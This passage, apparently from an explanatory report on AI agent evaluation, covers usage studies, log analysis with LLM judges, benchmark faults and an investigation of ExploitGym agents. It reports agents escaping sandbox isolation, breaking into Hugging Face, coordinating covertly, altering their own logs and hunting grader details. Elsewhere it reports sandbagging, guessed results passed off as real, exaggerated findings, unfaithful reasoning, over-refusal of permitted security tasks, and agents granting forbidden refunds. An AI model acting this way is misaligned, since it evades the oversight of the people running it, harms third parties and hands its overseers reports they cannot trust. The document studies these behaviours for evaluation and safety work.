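Epoch AI has adapted the method to code changes in the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch didn't have full transcripts, so METR's accuracy checks don't apply to its results. METR has since used Anthropic Insights to study usage before and after a model release, and Anthropic reports early signs that newer models save more time. Comparing models this way is probably more reliable than estimating the total time saved, because some of the errors should affect both models equally. But people may also give a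 new model different work, which could skew the comparison.

Anthropic estimated in a 2025 study that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company roughly halved this forecast after examining how often Claude failed, and that failures were more common on complex work.

### Why use is not the same as ability

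People may use a model for a task because it is good at the task, but also because they need help, trust the model or find it cheap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, although the scientists surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results. Claude may be worse at those activities, or scientists may prefer to do them themselves. The usage figures can't show which explanation is right.

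People also avoid tasks they expect a model to fail, so its success rate in real use can stay the same while it improves. Suppose there are 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. A model can do 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, and people try all the easy tasks but only ten hard ones. It succeeds on 40 + 2 = 42 of 60 attempts, or 70%. A better model can do 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, so people now try everything. It succeeds on 45 + 25 = 70 of 100 attempts, which is still 70%. On a fixed test of all 100 tasks, the score would rise from 50% to 70%.

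When people give up on a session, the cause may be the user or the model. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7%. This suggests that skill in directing the agent matters. But a model rated each user's expertise from the same transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could have made the user look less expert.

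Often nobody records whether the work succeeded. Anthropic counts a success as verified only if the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or clear confirmation from the user. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, and users of at least intermediate expertise in 28 to 33%. The figures rise to 77% and 91 to 92% if partial success counts and no hard evidence is required. Managers had the highest rate of verified success on coding tasks, but Anthropic suspects they may just be more likely to say when they are satisfied.

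Even verified success doesn't show whether anyone later used the code. To learn more about what happens after a session, Anthropic (2026) has added a survey to its regular usage studies, so some of the evidence again depends on what people remember.

### Misuse and the GTG-1002 campaign

Account records can reveal misuse that isn't visible in any one conversation. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that wrote search engine spam with the free version of Claude. Each request could look like ordinary writing help, but the pattern across accounts exposed the network, and Anthropic banned it.

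Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The attackers told Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing and divided the work into tasks that looked harmless. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them.

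Anthropic estimated from its records that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people made four to six critical decisions per campaign. It also reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. This admission makes the report somewhat more credible.

But outsiders couldn't check the main claims, because Anthropic released neither the transcripts nor indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders can search for). Critics also noted that the attackers had used common hacking tools and that few of the break-ins succeeded. Dan Tentler, a security researcher quoted by Ars Technica, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of Claude than everyone else does. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands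 of requests in total, often several per second.

Even if the 80 to 90% figure is accurate, a high share of the tactical work doesn't by itself show that the agent ran the campaign. In ordinary coding sessions, Claude makes about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, yet people still largely control what it does, though the two percentages measure different things. It would help to know what the people decided at those four to six points, and whether the attack would have failed without them.

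A developer's records also cover only its own systems. In its study of agents, Anthropic could not tell whether financial trades that Claude ordered had gone through, and it believed that many apparent data thefts were tests. To confirm a real break-in, investigators also need evidence from the victim's computers. Anthropic's models later broke into real websites during an evaluation, which makes it easier to believe that they can carry out attacks but doesn't confirm the details of GTG-1002.

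### Turning conversations into tests

Evaluators can use real conversations to build tests that resemble everyday work. They select a sample, remove private details, decide what a good answer would contain and give the same requests to several models. Anthropic built its test of research judgement in a similar way, from moments in its researchers' sessions.

If privacy rules out reusing the conversations, evaluators can write new tasks on the same topics. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes an Anthropic employee who says the company did this for training data. To stop Claude refusing harmless requests, it looked at the topics people raised and hired writers to produce new examples. The same method would work for tests, but the writers may make their tasks clearer and more complete than real requests, and therefore easier.

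A frozen conversation also has no user to answer a sensible question from a new model, and if the model takes a different approach, the rest of the recording no longer fits. Evaluators can have another model play the user, but then the result depends partly on how well that model imitates a person. Lepine and colleagues found that the value of a reply depended on what the user already knew, which suggests that the quality of the imitation matters.

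The mix of tasks also goes out of date. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. By April, a test built from October's sessions would give too much weight to fixing code. Evaluators could adjust the weights, but that wouldn't add uses that people had not yet tried in October. They could also build a new test every few months, but they would have to run older models on it to measure progress, and developers sometimes withdraw those models.

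## How are the logs of AI agents analysed?

Outsiders rarely see the conversations behind a developer's usage figures, but evaluators who run an agent on a test themselves can keep every transcript without risking any user's privacy. Because the logs can be very long (the nine-benchmark study by Kapoor and colleagues produced more than 2.5 billion tokens), evaluators read some transcripts themselves and use language models to search the rest.

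Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for log analysis. Evaluators should choose the question first, confirm that the logs contain what they need to answer it, get labels that people have checked, and only then measure how the labels relate to success and failure. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a more practical guide. Its steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, refine the question, build an automated search, validate it and use the results. The two papers have several authors in common, so their agreement isn't independent support for the method.

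### What a complete log contains

| Part of the log | Contents | What it helps an evaluator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task instructions, scaffold settings, tools, any system prompt for the model | What the agent knew, and whether its instructions conflicted |
| Execution | Reasoning, tool calls, and the environment's replies and error messages at each step | How the agent reached its answer |
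| Outputs | The submission, the reason the run stopped, and the grader's input, rubric and decision | Whether the agent gave up or hit a limit, and whether the grader made a mistake |

An agent's inputs can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider can each add instructions. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. The scaffold Kapoor and colleagues used included an instruction to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained what they had failed to find, and the benchmark graded the explanation as a wrong answer. Someone who saw only the benchmark's instructions would probably blame the models for these wrong answers.

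A model may also be able to tell from error messages that it is being tested. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, the error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers noticed this only later.

An evaluator doesn't always need the whole log. The record of an agent's actions alone may be enough to show that it did something impressive, but not to decide whether it cheated. Outside a test, investigators may also have to consider whether the agent altered the records.

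### Building a search for refusals

Dubois and colleagues illustrate their steps with Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden string. Models had scored lower than expected, and the researchers wanted to know whether to trust the result. They began by reading low-scoring transcripts. In several, the agent had refused to take a key step, calling it "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway.

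To get a rough count, they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed others, because different models refuse in different words. By then they had a narrower question, which was whether refusals were causing the failures, and they built an LLM judge to answer it. (They use the word "scanner" for any automated search of logs, from a keyword match to an LLM judge.)

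The judge sorted the transcripts into four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoids the task without saying so, and a persistent refusal. It had to read whole transcripts, since a model can refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the judge sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so the researchers clarified its role in the prompt. They also recommend making a judge cite the relevant messages, because judges sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

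On 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled, the judge scored 0.998 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases found. It also chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. (The paper names GPT-5 as the judge but credits these scores to Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model earned them.)

These scores are impressive, but they apply to an earlier version of the rubric, the written procedure for assigning labels. After seeing the validation results, the researchers widened the definition of "indirect refusal" to include agents that abandon a task by claiming it is unsolvable. They then checked the new version against the same validation set, although new transcripts would have been a stricter test.

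The wider definition also changes what the count measures. An agent that calls a puzzle unsolvable may be avoiding the work, or it may have tried and wrongly concluded that no solution exists. Avoiding the work is closer to a propensity, while reaching the wrong conclusion is closer to a limit on capability, so someone using the count to correct a capability score would want to separate the two cases.

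Dubois and colleagues built their judge in Inspect Scout, an open-source library. Scout can filter transcripts into a database, search them by keyword, run LLM judges and compare the judges' labels with human ones. If a judge's answer doesn't fit the required format, Scout prompts the judge again. Transluce's Docent also applies a rubric to thousands of transcripts, and has a tool for refining a broad question into a detailed decision procedure. With either tool, the evaluator still has to choose the question and check the labels.

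### Faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues tried out their principles on τ-Bench Airline, a customer service test developed by the company Sierra. A language model plays a customer. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's written policy.

A customer service agent needs to be reliable, so evaluators usually report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If there are T tasks, and the agent succeeds on cᵢ of its nᵢ attempts at task i, the estimate is

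pass^k = (1/T) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For pass^5, a task with eight successes in ten attempts contributes C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 56/252, or about 0.22. A task with four successes or fewer contributes nothing.

The researchers first searched logs from 13 models for tasks that almost every agent failed (success rates below 5%) and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, since both patterns suggest a fault in the test. They used these tasks to write a rubric, which two LLM judges applied to failed runs. The researchers then checked every task by hand and concluded that 25 of the 50 were faulty.

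| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The expected answer conflicts with the airline's policy | 9 | The answer key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The simulated customer confuses the direction of a flight |
| The database, tools or grading contain an error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

After finishing, they learned that a team at Amazon had already checked the same benchmark. The two groups of people agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. The LLM judges found nearly all the faults but raised many more false alarms.

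| Who checked | Tasks flagged | Share of the 25 faulty tasks found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 80% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 92% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 96% | 73% |

The last two columns treat the labels of Kirgis and colleagues as correct. By that standard, GPT-5 flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, so anyone who relied on it alone would have discarded almost half of them. Discarding only the 29 tasks that both judges flagged would still have removed at least six sound ones.

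### Did the faults hide real ability?

When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 across the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half.

The arithmetic allows a more modest reading. If x is the average on the 25 excluded tasks, then

(25 × 40.0% + 25 × x) / 50 = 20.8%,

so x = 1.6%. The agents had almost no consistent successes on those tasks, and removing tasks with scores near zero raises any average. Before the exclusion, the average model's score was equivalent to 10.4 reliable tasks out of 50. Afterwards it was equivalent to 10 out of 25. The number of tasks the agents could do reliably hardly changed, while the number of tasks in the test halved.

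The low pass^5 figure alone doesn't show that the faulty tasks were nearly impossible to pass once. If every agent had a 44% chance on each attempt, its chance of five successes in a row would also be about 1.6%. Many of the tasks probably were close to impossible, because the search began with tasks that agents almost never passed.

How much ability the faults concealed depends on how well the agents would do on the faulty tasks if they were repaired. If the agents scored r on that half, their average over all 50 tasks would be (40% + r)/2. If r were 40%, the average would be 40%, as Kirgis and colleagues imply. If the repaired tasks were harder than the others and r were 10%, the average would be 25%.

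The transcripts offer some direct evidence of ability that the benchmark's scores missed. Under the rubric, a judge could blame the benchmark for a failure only if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably met the customer's request. So the agent appears to have done the job in at least some runs that the benchmark scored as failures. But one acceptable run doesn't show that the agent would succeed in five out of five attempts.

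The rubric also required judges to stop if a run had passed, so it could find only faults that made scores too low. If some of the remaining 25 tasks accept bad answers, 40.0% is too high. A better test would be to repair the faulty tasks, check passes as carefully as failures, and run all 50 again. Until someone does that, the logs are a good reason to distrust the 20.8% but a weaker reason to replace it with 40.0%.

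### Agents that give in to customers

Real customers push for exceptions, and an agent that grants them could cost an airline a lot of money. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is told to press the agent to break the policy. Kirgis and colleagues used an LLM judge to find the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

Under the rubric, a case counted only if the policy forbade the request, the customer argued for it, and the agent took or promised the forbidden action as a result. Cancelling the wrong booking by mistake didn't count.

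GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline that compared only their scores would miss this difference. The exact ratio is uncertain because it is based on only 13 tasks, and real customers may use arguments that a simulated one wouldn't. Still, the comparison shows that two agents can fail equally often for different reasons, some of which matter much more to an airline than others.

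### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

Kapoor and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis on a larger scale for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They used Docent, with GPT-5 as the judge, to search 2,184 transcripts from four of their nine benchmarks. They looked for violations of instructions, tool errors, obstacles in the environment, attempts to verify an answer, successful corrections and shortcuts.

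Under the fourth principle of Kirgis and colleagues, an evaluator should compare how often a behaviour occurs in failed and in successful runs before calling it the cause of failure. This is meant to prevent evaluators from reading only the failed runs and blaming whatever went wrong in most of them.

| Benchmark | What the judge flagged | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Tool error | 98% | 100% |
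| CORE-Bench (reproducing published research) | Tool error | 90% | 84% |
| CORE-Bench | Broken instruction | 63% | 28% |
| AssistantBench | Broken instruction | 67% | 45% |
| AssistantBench | Obstacle in the environment | 56% | 2% |

On SciCode, tool errors appeared in nearly every failed run and in every successful one, so agents evidently recover from most of them. This is a reason to be careful with the claim that tool errors account for at least half of failures in many agent evaluations, because that share could simply reflect how common the errors are.

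The result in the last row looks strongest in large part because of how an obstacle was defined. On AssistantBench, the judge was supposed to flag an obstacle only when a run ended without a final answer, for instance because the browser crashed. A run with no answer can hardly succeed, so a large difference was almost guaranteed.

Evaluators can measure how strongly a behaviour is associated with success using a risk ratio, the success rate with the behaviour divided by the success rate without it. On CORE-Bench, agents that recovered from a failed search of the project's files succeeded 28.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the rest, a ratio of about 3. The ratio for verifying an answer ranged from 1.13 on CORE-Bench to 1.87 on SciCode.

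Even if agents that check their work succeed more often, telling an agent to check its work may not help, because a stronger model may both check more and solve more. Evaluators can reduce this problem with a statistical model that accounts for differences between models and tasks, but an experiment would be better. They could save the state of a run when an error occurs, correct the error and let the agent continue. Kapoor and colleagues say this experiment was beyond their computing budget.

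People also checked samples of the judge's flags and agreed with 87% of 49 flags on AssistantBench, all 31 on CORE-Bench and 94% of 36 on τ-Bench. They did not measure how many cases the judge had missed, because confirming a flag is much easier than reading a long transcript and being sure it contains nothing to flag. The individual examples are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the true rates could be higher than the published ones.

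By analysing agent logs, Kapoor and colleagues found a problem that the scores had not revealed. The official τ-Bench scaffold came with a file of worked examples to show agents how to handle a request, and some of these examples were questions from the test itself. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold, and they excluded all of its scores.

The transcripts were still of some use. The cases of agents charging the wrong credit card came from this scaffold, as did one in which an agent charged $2,010 to a customer whose budget was $1,000. Leaked examples should have made the agents' job easier, so they don't explain these mistakes.

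The logs also show whether an agent used an answer it found. On AssistantBench, agents came across the correct answer online in eight cases. In one, GPT-4.1 found the answer in a summary of a research paper, decided not to use it and continued with the task. A search only for visits to the benchmark's data would have counted this as cheating.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose an LLM judge flags 12% of transcripts for some behaviour. To estimate the true rate, an evaluator needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of transcripts with the behaviour that it flags) and its specificity (the share of transcripts without the behaviour that it does not flag). People can estimate both by labelling a sample of transcripts. Say the sensitivity q₁ is 0.90 and the specificity q₀ is 0.95.

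If θ is the true rate, the share that the judge flags is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

The first term is the real cases that it catches and the second is the false alarms. Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for correcting the results of imperfect tests:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85 ≈ 8.2%.

Out of 1,000 transcripts, about 82 contain the behaviour. The judge correctly flags 74 of them and wrongly flags 46 of the other 918. More than a third of its flags are wrong, even though it is right at least 90% of the time both on transcripts that contain the behaviour and on those that don't. With these error rates, the raw share of flagged transcripts overstates the frequency of any behaviour that occurs in less than a third of transcripts and understates that of anything more common.

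The corrected figure is itself uncertain, because it depends on a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Here n is the number of transcripts the judge labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of transcripts that people have labelled as lacking and as having the behaviour. With 10,000 judged transcripts and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% interval is about 3.5% to 13%. With the adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend for small samples, it is about 2% to 12%. Both intervals are so wide that correcting 12% to 8.2% may give a false impression of precision.

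Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, because its term in the formula has a weight of (1 − θ)², or 0.84, while the term for sensitivity has a weight of θ², or 0.007. People with time to label more transcripts should therefore mostly choose ones without the behaviour. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

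The correction also works badly when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) focuses on the denominator, J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. As J falls, calibration errors affect the result more. J works out at about 0.44 for GPT-5 and 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two models that looked for faulty τ-Bench tasks.

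Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when a behaviour is more common in one set of transcripts than in another, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler objects to measuring these rates once and reusing them for every model, because one model's work may be harder for the judge to grade than another's.

Suppose model A shows a bad behaviour in 8% of runs and model B in 5%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for A and only 0.90 for B. It flags 11.8% of A's runs and 14.0% of B's. If the evaluator corrects both figures using the judge's error rates on A, the estimates are 8.0% for A and 10.6% for B, so the better model looks worse.

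Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, when LLM judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. He recommends measuring J separately for each model before comparing them. This requires many of the human labels that the judge would otherwise save, at least until the evaluator has established that the judge treats the models alike.

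### When the behaviour is rare

When a behaviour is very rare, a small error in the judge's estimated specificity can make the correction useless. Suppose 10 transcripts out of 10,000 show an agent tampering with its grader. The same judge catches nine of them and raises about 500 false alarms, so it flags 5.09% of the transcripts. If the evaluator estimates the specificity as 0.96 instead of the true 0.95, the corrected rate is about 1.3%, roughly 13 times the true rate of 0.1%. If the estimate is 0.94, the corrected rate is negative.

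The judge works better as a filter, with people reading all 509 transcripts it flagged. They would confirm nine cases, which is enough to show that the agent sometimes does this. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with a broad search. For example, an evaluator looking for agents that cheat by searching the web could first flag every use of the internet and then read those transcripts closely.

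The cases that the filter misses are harder to count. If people read a random 300 of the 9,491 unflagged transcripts and found nothing, as many as 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 94, could still contain the behaviour. Evaluators can instead write artificial transcripts that contain the behaviour and see how many the filter catches. This takes much less work, but artificial cases may be more obvious than real ones, which could make the filter look more sensitive than it is.

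### What a chain of thought can show

Agents often write out their reasoning before they act, so their plans may appear in that reasoning first. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test, then answered honestly. Its answer would have looked the same if it had never considered doing badly. In another case, o3 looked for a leaked solution and didn't find one, so its score alone would have looked like an ordinary failure.

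An agent's reasoning can also reveal that an answer is a guess. On a CORE-Bench task, an agent had to run simulations and report which of several scheduling programs used the most energy. It couldn't complete the simulations, so it wrote that it would give the "most plausible answers" based on how such programs typically behave. If the guess had been right, the grader could not have distinguished it from a reproduced result.

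This evidence is strongest when it matches what the agent did. In the CORE-Bench case, a reader can check the tool calls to see whether any simulation finished. A statement with no matching action is harder to interpret, because models write down many ideas that they do not act on.

Reasoning that mentions nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence. Dubois and colleagues cite 2023 research by Turpin and others on unfaithful explanations, in which a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect what led to its answer. For instance, a model might copy a remembered solution and then write a plausible derivation of it. So an evaluator who searches the reasoning for the word "cheat" and finds nothing has learned little about whether the agent cheated. Searching the agent's actions, such as the files it opened and the websites it visited, would be more informative.

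Some logs don't include the model's reasoning, depending on the model and setup. Training could also make the reasoning less useful. If a developer penalised a model for writing about shortcuts, the model might stop taking them or only stop writing about them. Similarly, if a newer model is less likely than an older one to mention that it is in a test, it may be less aware of tests or just less explicit. One of Dubois and colleagues' example searches records whether a model voices this suspicion only in its private reasoning or also in its messages, which at least helps locate a change.

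### Cost and circularity

One objection to log analysis is that it costs too much. Strong models have to read very long transcripts, often several times while the evaluator refines the rubric, and the money might be better spent on more tasks or more attempts. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the judge reads each transcript only a few times, whereas an agent has to reprocess its growing history at every step. They also think an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely than from running extra attempts.

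The runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens of logs. GPT-5 then cost $1.25 per million input tokens, so one full reading of the logs would have cost about $3,100, or 8% of the cost of the runs. Ten full readings would have cost just over $31,000, but evaluators can develop a rubric on a small sample and apply only the final version to all the logs. These estimates leave out GPT-5's written answers and the hours people spend checking them.

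A second objection is that log analysis is circular. If evaluators don't trust an automated score, it seems odd to trust an LLM judge, and checking each judge with another could go on forever. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still analyse transcripts competently.

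The evidence supports this for some questions more than others. A judge could recognise refusals almost perfectly, at least under the first definition. But deciding whether the agent or the benchmark caused a failure requires comparing the policy, the answer key and the database, and GPT-5 got this wrong on 12 of the 25 sound tasks.

Evaluators avoid an endless chain of judges checking judges by having people label a sample of transcripts, and they need a new sample whenever they change the judge. People also make labelling errors. Two careful teams disagreed about nine of the 50 τ-Bench tasks, and a judge's measured accuracy can depend on which team's labels the evaluator uses. When people disagree this often, evaluators can publish the disputed transcripts with the labels, so that others can see how much the result depends on those cases.

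## What did investigators learn from the logs of the Hugging Face attack?

People who disagree about labels, as the two teams that checked τ-Bench did, can reread the transcripts. In August 2026, three investigators studied a set of logs far too large for that, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI. Some of the agents they were studying had also altered their own records.

The logs came from OpenAI's tests of two models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to obtain a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but from 8 July 2026, many agents got around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and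 13 July, ran code on 41 production workers (the server processes that handle its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a break-in, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

OpenAI then let outsiders study the logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did that week and the reasons they gave. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

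### What the investigators had to work with

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, partly to find out how the company had put the data together. Their main evidence was two sets of logs. The first was a copy of the message board the agents had set up. Its 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files, and together they made up over 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw chains of thought. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

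Neither the messages nor the transcripts were enough alone. The messages were terse and full of abbreviations, so a reader often needed the transcript of the agent that wrote them to understand them. For example, the investigators first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, when they had far more transcripts, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

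### Tracing messages to their authors

An AI analyst traced messages by searching the transcripts for the actions that had posted them. The investigators could also use this method to test whether they had all the transcripts they needed. If they picked messages at random and couldn't trace them, some transcripts had to be missing.

In the first such test, the investigators traced only three of 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face to their authors. They were working from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had supplied by the second visit, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. Because the sample was so small, the 95% interval for the share of authors in the data still ran from 16% to 68%. OpenAI then tried about 300 messages and traced 25% of them, which narrows the interval to roughly 20% to 30% and makes clear that most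 of the attack was missing.

OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it used a simple search for runs that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues repeated the test with 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of another six, but could not trace the remaining one.

To see what one miss in 100 can establish, let p be the true share of messages whose authors are missing from the data. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is the value of p at which a sample of 100 would contain one miss or none only 2.5% of the time:

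(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.025.

This gives p ≈ 5.4%. The same method gives the other intervals below.

| What is missing | Misses in 100 | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| The author's transcript | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| The author's transcript, if there had been one more miss | 2 | 0.2% to 7% |
| The action that posted the message | 7 | 3% to 14% |

Wijk and colleagues say the agents in their data produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. Their best estimate is 99%, but the sample alone can't quite exclude a figure just below 95%. A single message makes a noticeable difference to the estimate, and the published breakdown of the results adds up to 101, so there is a small counting error somewhere.

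The test's sample also could not include agents that read the board without posting, or messages that agents sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimates, however, that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages passing through the same internal service.

Most of the transcripts had small gaps. Some stopped too early, and others lost a stretch when the agent's computing environment crashed and reset to an earlier state, which also erased the agent's memory of that stretch. One agent sent two of the 100 sampled messages during such a gap, and later remarked in its reasoning on messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. The investigators separately estimated that resets had removed 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board.

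### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave a rough start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. Without those, it is hard to tell which agent made a discovery and which ones copied it. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance after asking its computer for the date, and spread the steps in between evenly. If an agent saw the time t₁ and then, n steps later, the time t₂, the estimated time of step k is

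t₁ + (k/n)(t₂ − t₁).

Suppose an agent sees that the time is 14:00 and, 40 steps later, that it is 14:10. The method assumes the steps are evenly spaced, so it puts step 20 at 14:05. But if one of the first few steps took eight minutes, step 20 happened at about 14:09.

The investigators measured such errors by hiding known times one by one and predicting each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to come in clusters, and times inside a cluster are easy to predict.

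The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of these, the agent had seen a clock, and the investigators' times were right to within seconds. They had estimated the other ten times, and all were right to within a few minutes. This is reassuring, but the sample is small, as it was for the unanimous answers in Anthropic's survey. Ten out of ten is still compatible with up to 26% of all their estimates being off by more than a few minutes.

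Timing errors of minutes hardly affect an account of events over five days, but they can change which agent appears to have acted first. Three agents seem to have altered their own records before the agent whose method others adopted. They may have been first but not publicised it well, or the estimated times may be wrong.

### What the agents could do together

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The 700 figure comes from an AI search of the transcripts, for which Wijk and colleagues report no error rate. But even if the search missed 10% of the participants and wrongly counted 10% of the other agents, the true number would be only slightly higher, at about 725.

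The agents divided up the work. The one that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. This newcomer was the second agent to call itself PHASEONE. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it, which suggests that between 15% and 49% of all the agents had.

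The agents also developed rules for using shared resources, with mixed success. One agent noticed that a shared file had disappeared and its owner wasn't answering. It checked how others had dealt with an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. When agents began to worry about impersonation, at least 19 of them adopted digital signatures, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

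Together, the agents achieved some things that no agent could have achieved alone. An agent normally stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the grader handles that answer. On the board, agents that were nearly out of budget volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, and the others learned from the results. One of these experiments revealed the beginning of the command that ran the grader.

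Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability, even one running for a very long time, would probably not have matched several of the group's other results. This is plausible, but they did not compare the group with agents working alone. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

The group's biggest mistake supports that doubt. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. However, under the task instructions, only the intended flaw counted, and the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym. They concluded that the grader would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and scored full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking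 for ways to get past the check they expected, and they never found a general method.

Hugging Face's losses confirm that the agents could carry out a real attack, at least under these conditions. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, with some safeguards off and budgets that let some run for days. The logs give only a lower bound on what the agents could have done, because many stopped abruptly at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven that the AI analyst had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why they stopped, but suspect that an outside process shut them down.

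### Why the agents said they joined

It is harder to establish why the agents attacked Hugging Face, because most of the evidence is their own written reasoning. An AI analyst labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one.

| Reason the agent gave | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
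| To find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To see what it could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

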